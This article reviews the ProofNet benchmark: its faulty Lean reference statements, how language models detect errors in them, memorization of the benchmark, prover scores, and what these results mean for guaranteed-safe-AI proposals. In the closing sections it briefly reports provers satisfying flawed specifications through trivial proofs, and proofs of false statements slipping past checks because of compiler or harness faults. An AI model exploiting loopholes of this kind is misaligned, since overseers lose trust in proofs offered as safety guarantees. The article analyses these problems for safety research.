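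Human graders can ignore a bad reference when grading translations, because they can compare each one with the English exercise. A program such as BEq+ compares the translation with the reference instead. An and colleagues point out that a correct translation then fails if the reference is wrong, which caps scores, and that a wrong translation passes if it repeats the reference's error. Because 204 of the 367 references are unfaithful, a perfect translator would score at most 44% on a perfect test of equivalence.

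Faulty references also make models look more alike. Suppose one model translates 80% of the exercises correctly and another 40%, and faulty references are spread evenly over their successes. If 44% of the references are right, the models score about 36% and 18% from their correct translations, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 18. Accidental matches can shrink it further, since the weaker model makes more errors that might match those in the references. Poiroux raised a related worry in 2024 that faulty references would favour models whose mistakes resemble human ones.

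### Finding the errors with language models

Checking hundreds of statements by hand is slow, so An and colleagues used a language model to help. How well a model checks statements depends heavily on what it is asked to report.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems from four benchmarks, 13 of them from ProofNet, and asked about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning detected 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. A human still has to check each of the many statements it flags.

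Feng and colleagues ran a more detailed test with newer models in October 2026. Their benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 pairs of informal and formal mathematics, including 77 from ProofNet-Verified, 46 of them unfaithful. The model receives each pair with the relevant definitions and conventions, and has to match each part of the informal text with the corresponding Lean code and label each match as faithful or unfaithful. A condition missing from the Lean code counts as a defect with no matching code.

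OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects. Feng and colleagues inferred a verdict on each whole statement from Astra's labels, and these verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. Astra was much less successful at locating the defects. It found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. Under a more lenient scoring rule, which lets one broad match count for several annotated defects, these figures rose to 39.2% and 9.8%.

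Feng and colleagues also report an F1 score for defects, which combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model reports, and gives partial credit for marking part of the right text. Astra scored 47.8% overall and 44.4% on the ProofNet-Verified items, where Kimi K3 was next with 36.8%. These results suggest that a model can be good for initial screening of faulty statements but poor for guiding repairs, since someone who fixes only the defect it reports may leave another in place.

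Missing context causes a different kind of failure. Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text for 85 statements, so the verdict depended on a convention missing from the model's input. For Euclid's theorem on isosceles triangles, for example, it depends on whether an equilateral triangle counts as isosceles. Astra identified the verdict as undetermined in 28.2% of cases. When the convention was included, Astra almost always judged the same statements correctly. This matters for ProofNet, which supplies the text of each exercise but not the chapter it comes from.

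### Memorization

A model's training data may also contain the benchmark. Poiroux thought it did little harm that ChatGPT could recall a ProofNet exercise in English. This is a good argument for translation, where the English text is the question and the Lean statement is the answer. It is weaker for proving because, as Rute pointed out in the parallel discussion, a familiar problem usually has an English proof somewhere online, and a model that has learned the proof only has to translate it into Lean.

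Rute also thought one could no longer assume that models hadn't trained on the English–Lean pairs, at least those in Lean 3. Poiroux partly agreed, and noted that each new version of the benchmark increases the risk of this. At the time, most closed models' training data still ended before 2024, when the first Lean 4 port appeared, but Poiroux expected this to remain true for only a few more months. The developers of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, had removed ProofNet from their training data. Rute replied that nobody outside Meta could be sure about the Meta model they had built Llemma on. Poiroux answered that Meta's main training data ended in September 2022, before ProofNet's release, but conceded that its later fine-tuning data might include the benchmark.

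At least one case of exposure is documented. Lean Workbook, a training set of about 57,000 informal and formal statements, was produced partly with a model that its creators had trained on ProofNet and another benchmark. Poiroux and colleagues therefore tested models trained on Lean Workbook only on RLM25, a set of 619 statements from recent research projects in Lean, and not on ProofNet. A model that has memorized ProofNet's Lean statements will also tend to reproduce their errors, and a program that grades against those statements will mark the errors as correct.

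## Proving the theorems, and what the results mean for safety by formal proof

Azerbayev and colleagues reported no attempts at formal proof in their 2023 paper, despite its title, *ProofNet: Autoformalizing and Formally Proving Undergraduate-Level Mathematics*. The first scores came later that year from Yang and colleagues, who released *LeanDojo*, a set of tools that connects language models to Lean, and ReProver, a small model that looks up relevant mathlib theorems before suggesting each proof step. With one search per exercise, ReProver proved 13.8% of the Lean 3 statements, and its proofs exposed several errors in them.

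DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, followed in 2024. It scored 25.3% using a tree search with a budget of 25,600 attempts per exercise, according to *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025).

### How a prover is scored

Proofs need no human grader, because Lean accepts or rejects each one. A language model usually writes a different proof each time, so a prover can make many attempts at a theorem and needs only one to succeed. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers often make a larger number, n, count the successes, m, and calculate

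pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a prover makes four attempts at a theorem and one succeeds. There are six ways to choose two of the four attempts, and three of them leave out the success, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. A benchmark score is the average of these figures over all the theorems.

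In *OProver*, David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues (2026) make 64 attempts at each theorem and report pass@32. A theorem that their prover solves once counts as 50%, and one solved twice counts as 75%. Their best ProofNet score, 33.2%, is an average of these percentages, so it does not correspond to a whole number of the 186 test exercises.

Extra attempts help more with proving than with translation, because Lean can identify one correct proof among a thousand wrong ones but can't check whether a translation that type-checks is faithful.

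### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Most developers report scores on the 186 test exercises. The systems below are all open-weight models or combinations of them, and anyone can download the models' parameters.

| System | Parameters | Attempts per exercise | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 7 billion | 32 | 23.0% | Cao and colleagues, quoted |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671 billion | 32 | 30.5% | Cao and colleagues, quoted |
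| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671 billion | 1,024 | 37.1% | Cao and colleagues, quoted |
| DSP+ | Three models, 7 to 671 billion | 128 | 32.8% | Cao and colleagues, own test |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 32 billion | 32 | 22.0% | Ma and colleagues, own test |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | 560 billion | 32 | 19.9% | Ma and colleagues, quoted |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover with tools | 560 billion | 32 | 36.1% | Ma and colleagues, quoted |
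| OProver-32B | 32 billion | 32, with revisions | 33.2% | Ma and colleagues, own test |

DSP+ combines existing models without new training. One general-purpose model drafts a proof in English, a second turns the draft into a Lean outline with gaps, and a small prover and a search program fill the gaps. OProver retrieves similar proofs that Lean has already accepted, writes a new proof, and revises it when Lean returns an error.

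Small gaps in this table mean little. When Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B themselves, with the same number of attempts on a test set of the same size, it scored 18.1% instead of 23.0%. That 4.9-point difference is larger than OProver's lead over DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, whose score Ma and colleagues quoted without repeating the test.

Attempts also differ in how much work they involve. One attempt by OProver can include several rounds of revision. When Ma and colleagues allowed only the first round, its score fell from 33.2% to 25.8%, and without the retrieved proofs it fell further, to 24.7%. When they counted every revision as a separate attempt, OProver-32B scored 25.6% with 8 attempts and 32.8% with 256. Doubling from 128 to 256 attempts added only 0.9 points.

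Comparisons within one team's experiments are more reliable. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained two 7-billion-parameter provers to use Lean's error messages and tested them on the DeepSeek port. With 128 attempts, the version built on Kimina-Prover scored 18.2%, compared with 11.8% for the original. The version built on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 25.2%, about the same as the original's 25.4%. Ji and colleagues suggest that it did not improve because DeepSeek's earlier training had already brought out most of what their method could add.

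Some papers use all 371 exercises. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) report that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 15.6% of the full set (58 of 371) with 64 attempts, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it solved 22.0% of the test half (about 41 of 186) with only 32. If both were right about the test half, the prover would have solved only about 17 of the 185 validation exercises, even with 64 attempts. The validation half would have to be much harder, so differences in the prompts, the Lean version or the statements probably explain part of the gap. In their own experiment, Li, Tian and Wang raised the same model's score to 24.3% by training it to repair failed proofs.

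### The highest possible score

False statements limit all these scores. By the count behind ProofNet-Verified, even a perfect prover could prove only 263 of 367 statements, or 71.7%. If the test half has the same share of false statements, OProver's 33.2% is about 46% of what is provable, and DeepSeek's 37.1% is about 52%.

A prover that reached the ceiling would prove 263 formal statements, but only 163 of those proofs would establish what the textbook exercise asked for. The same audit classified the other 100 statements as unfaithful but not false, so their proofs might establish something easier, harder or different.

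### Harder tests and current models

Specialised open-weight provers are no longer the best AI systems for proving theorems in Lean. On PutnamBench, which has about 670 problems from the Putnam Competition, the best model that Li, Tian and Wang trained solved 110. They list 668 for Aleph, a closed system from Logical Intelligence. They caution that such systems depend on very large models and a lot of computation, so the two results are not directly comparable.

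The strongest systems have improved quickly on textbook problems, which make up most of ProofNet. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, in areas such as measure theory, algebraic geometry and logic. Experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each. A model gets the problem in English and in Lean, a search tool for mathlib, a tool for running Lean code, and 40 turns to submit a proof. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of the problems. It took an average of 67 minutes and $1.34 per problem.

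Vals AI, the company behind that benchmark, now runs a leaderboard with the same tools and turn limit on 100 private problems. By 29 October, four systems had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026): Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Logical Intelligence's AlephProver. Sonnet 5.5 averaged 56 cents and less than six minutes per problem. Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier revisions, but scores within this leaderboard show how fast the models have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 26%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 99%.

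ProofNet's published scores lag behind current models. Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 19.9% on ProofNet with 32 attempts, according to figures quoted by Ma and colleagues. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 91% on the more advanced problems in ProofBench, where it has tools to test its work. A current model with the same tools would probably do far better on ProofNet than any model in the table above, though false statements in the benchmark would limit its score.

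A low score on ProofBench doesn't always mean a model is weak at mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 16%, mainly because it usually ran out of turns without submitting anything. Nearly every proof it did submit was correct.

The leaderboard also accepts `native_decide`, a command that proves a claim by running compiled code, so a proof that uses it depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. An earlier version of the grader rejected such proofs, which lowered seven models' scores by one problem each. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding or restricting the command in benchmarks, because bugs in compiled code have allowed people to prove false statements with it. Whether to allow the command makes little difference to a leaderboard, but it would matter a great deal for a proof that someone relied on for safety.

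### Guaranteed safe AI

The ProofNet paper makes no claims about AI safety. Its results matter to the subject because some researchers want to make AI systems safe by proving mathematically that they will not cause certain kinds of harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
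- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For software that controls a drug-infusion pump, the world model would predict the amount of the drug in a patient's blood from the pump's settings, and the specification would set an upper limit. The verifier would then prove that the software never lets the predicted amount exceed this limit. If the model overestimates how quickly a patient clears the drug, the proof remains valid but the patient may receive too much. The same is true if someone enters the limit in the wrong units.

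ProofNet's proving scores are relevant to the verifier. Its translation scores are some evidence about the ability to write specifications, since both tasks involve putting an intention into formal language. But translating a textbook exercise is easier, because the exercise is already precise, whereas people often express safety requirements in words such as "harm" that have no agreed definition. ProofNet does not test world models, because mathematical theorems, such as those about groups, contain no predictions about anything outside mathematics.

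### Would cheap proofs be enough?

One reason for optimism is that AI could make formal proof cheaper. Formal proof has long been too laborious for most software, and Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, call proof effort a bottleneck even for experts with good tools. If an AI can write a difficult proof for less than a dollar, developers could verify far more software than they do now. They also wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small checker can test its proof. This is a major advantage if a capable AI might be unreliable or deceptive.

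But mathematical skill might not carry over to this work. Proofs about mathematics mostly use mathlib, which every prover has seen in training, while proofs about a compiler or a network protocol rely on definitions its developers wrote for that project alone. VeriSoftBench tests this with 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including compilers, programming languages and cryptographic circuits. On average, each theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project.

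Xin and colleagues tested each model both with only the project material relevant to the known proof and with the whole project, or as much of it as would fit.

| Model | Relevant material only | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for mathematics, did much worse than its 22.0% on ProofNet. It had only 8 attempts here instead of 32, and Xin and colleagues could not separate the effect of fewer attempts from that of unfamiliar definitions or long chains of dependencies. The general-purpose models held up better. On FormalProofBench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 18.5% and GPT-5.2 13.5%. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but they give no sign that software proofs are much harder for general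 models than graduate mathematics.

Theorems that relied on long chains of definitions were harder to prove. Given only the relevant material, Gemini 3 Pro proved 38.0% of theorems whose longest chain had one to three steps and 21.1% of those with seven or more. In the two largest projects, it proved 17.6% of theorems when given only the relevant material and 10.9% when given as much of the project as would fit. These models date from late 2025, before the jump in ProofBench scores, so their results probably understate what current systems can do.

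VeriSoftBench gives every model a finished theorem to prove, so it doesn't test whether developers have chosen the right theorem. Andrew Dickson focuses on this problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. The dangers that worry people most, such as engineered viruses, involve biology and human behaviour. No one has models of these that are detailed enough to support strong guarantees, or the measurements to feed into them, and better theorem provers would not supply either.

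The history of formal verification supports Dickson's concern about specifications. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, whose developers had to revise its specification repeatedly before it matched what they intended. For ProofNet, people proficient in Lean translated short, precise exercises, but a later audit found more than half of the statements unfaithful. A safety specification would be longer, and there would be no textbook to check it against.

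Powerful provers can make a bad specification more dangerous, because they are good at finding easy ways to satisfy it. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than Erdős had meant. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, no one noticed the mistake in the formal statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Some provers' proofs have also been accepted without being checked by the kernel, because of faults in the surrounding software.

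But the Aristotle case also suggests that provers can help find faulty statements, since the suspiciously easy proof revealed the error. Cao and colleagues likewise found eight incorrect statements in another benchmark, miniF2F, by examining the steps that DSP+ could not prove. Developers with cheap provers could test a specification before relying on it, for example by trying to prove that it permits something it should forbid. This would catch contradictions and obvious loopholes, but would miss the absence of a requirement that nobody thought to include.

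Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Proponents accept that a guarantee holds only relative to a world model, but they argue that the model can be deliberately cautious without describing the world completely. For the infusion pump, engineers could assume the slowest plausible clearance of the drug instead of predicting each patient's metabolism, and a proof under that assumption would cover everyone who clears it faster. Proponents also expect AI to help people write and check the models and specifications.

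This is a good answer for systems with a narrow job and well-understood surroundings, where engineers can state the worst case with some confidence. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose AI that can write to anyone, run code and hire people. A model cautious enough to cover everything such an AI might cause could rule out nearly everything useful it might do.
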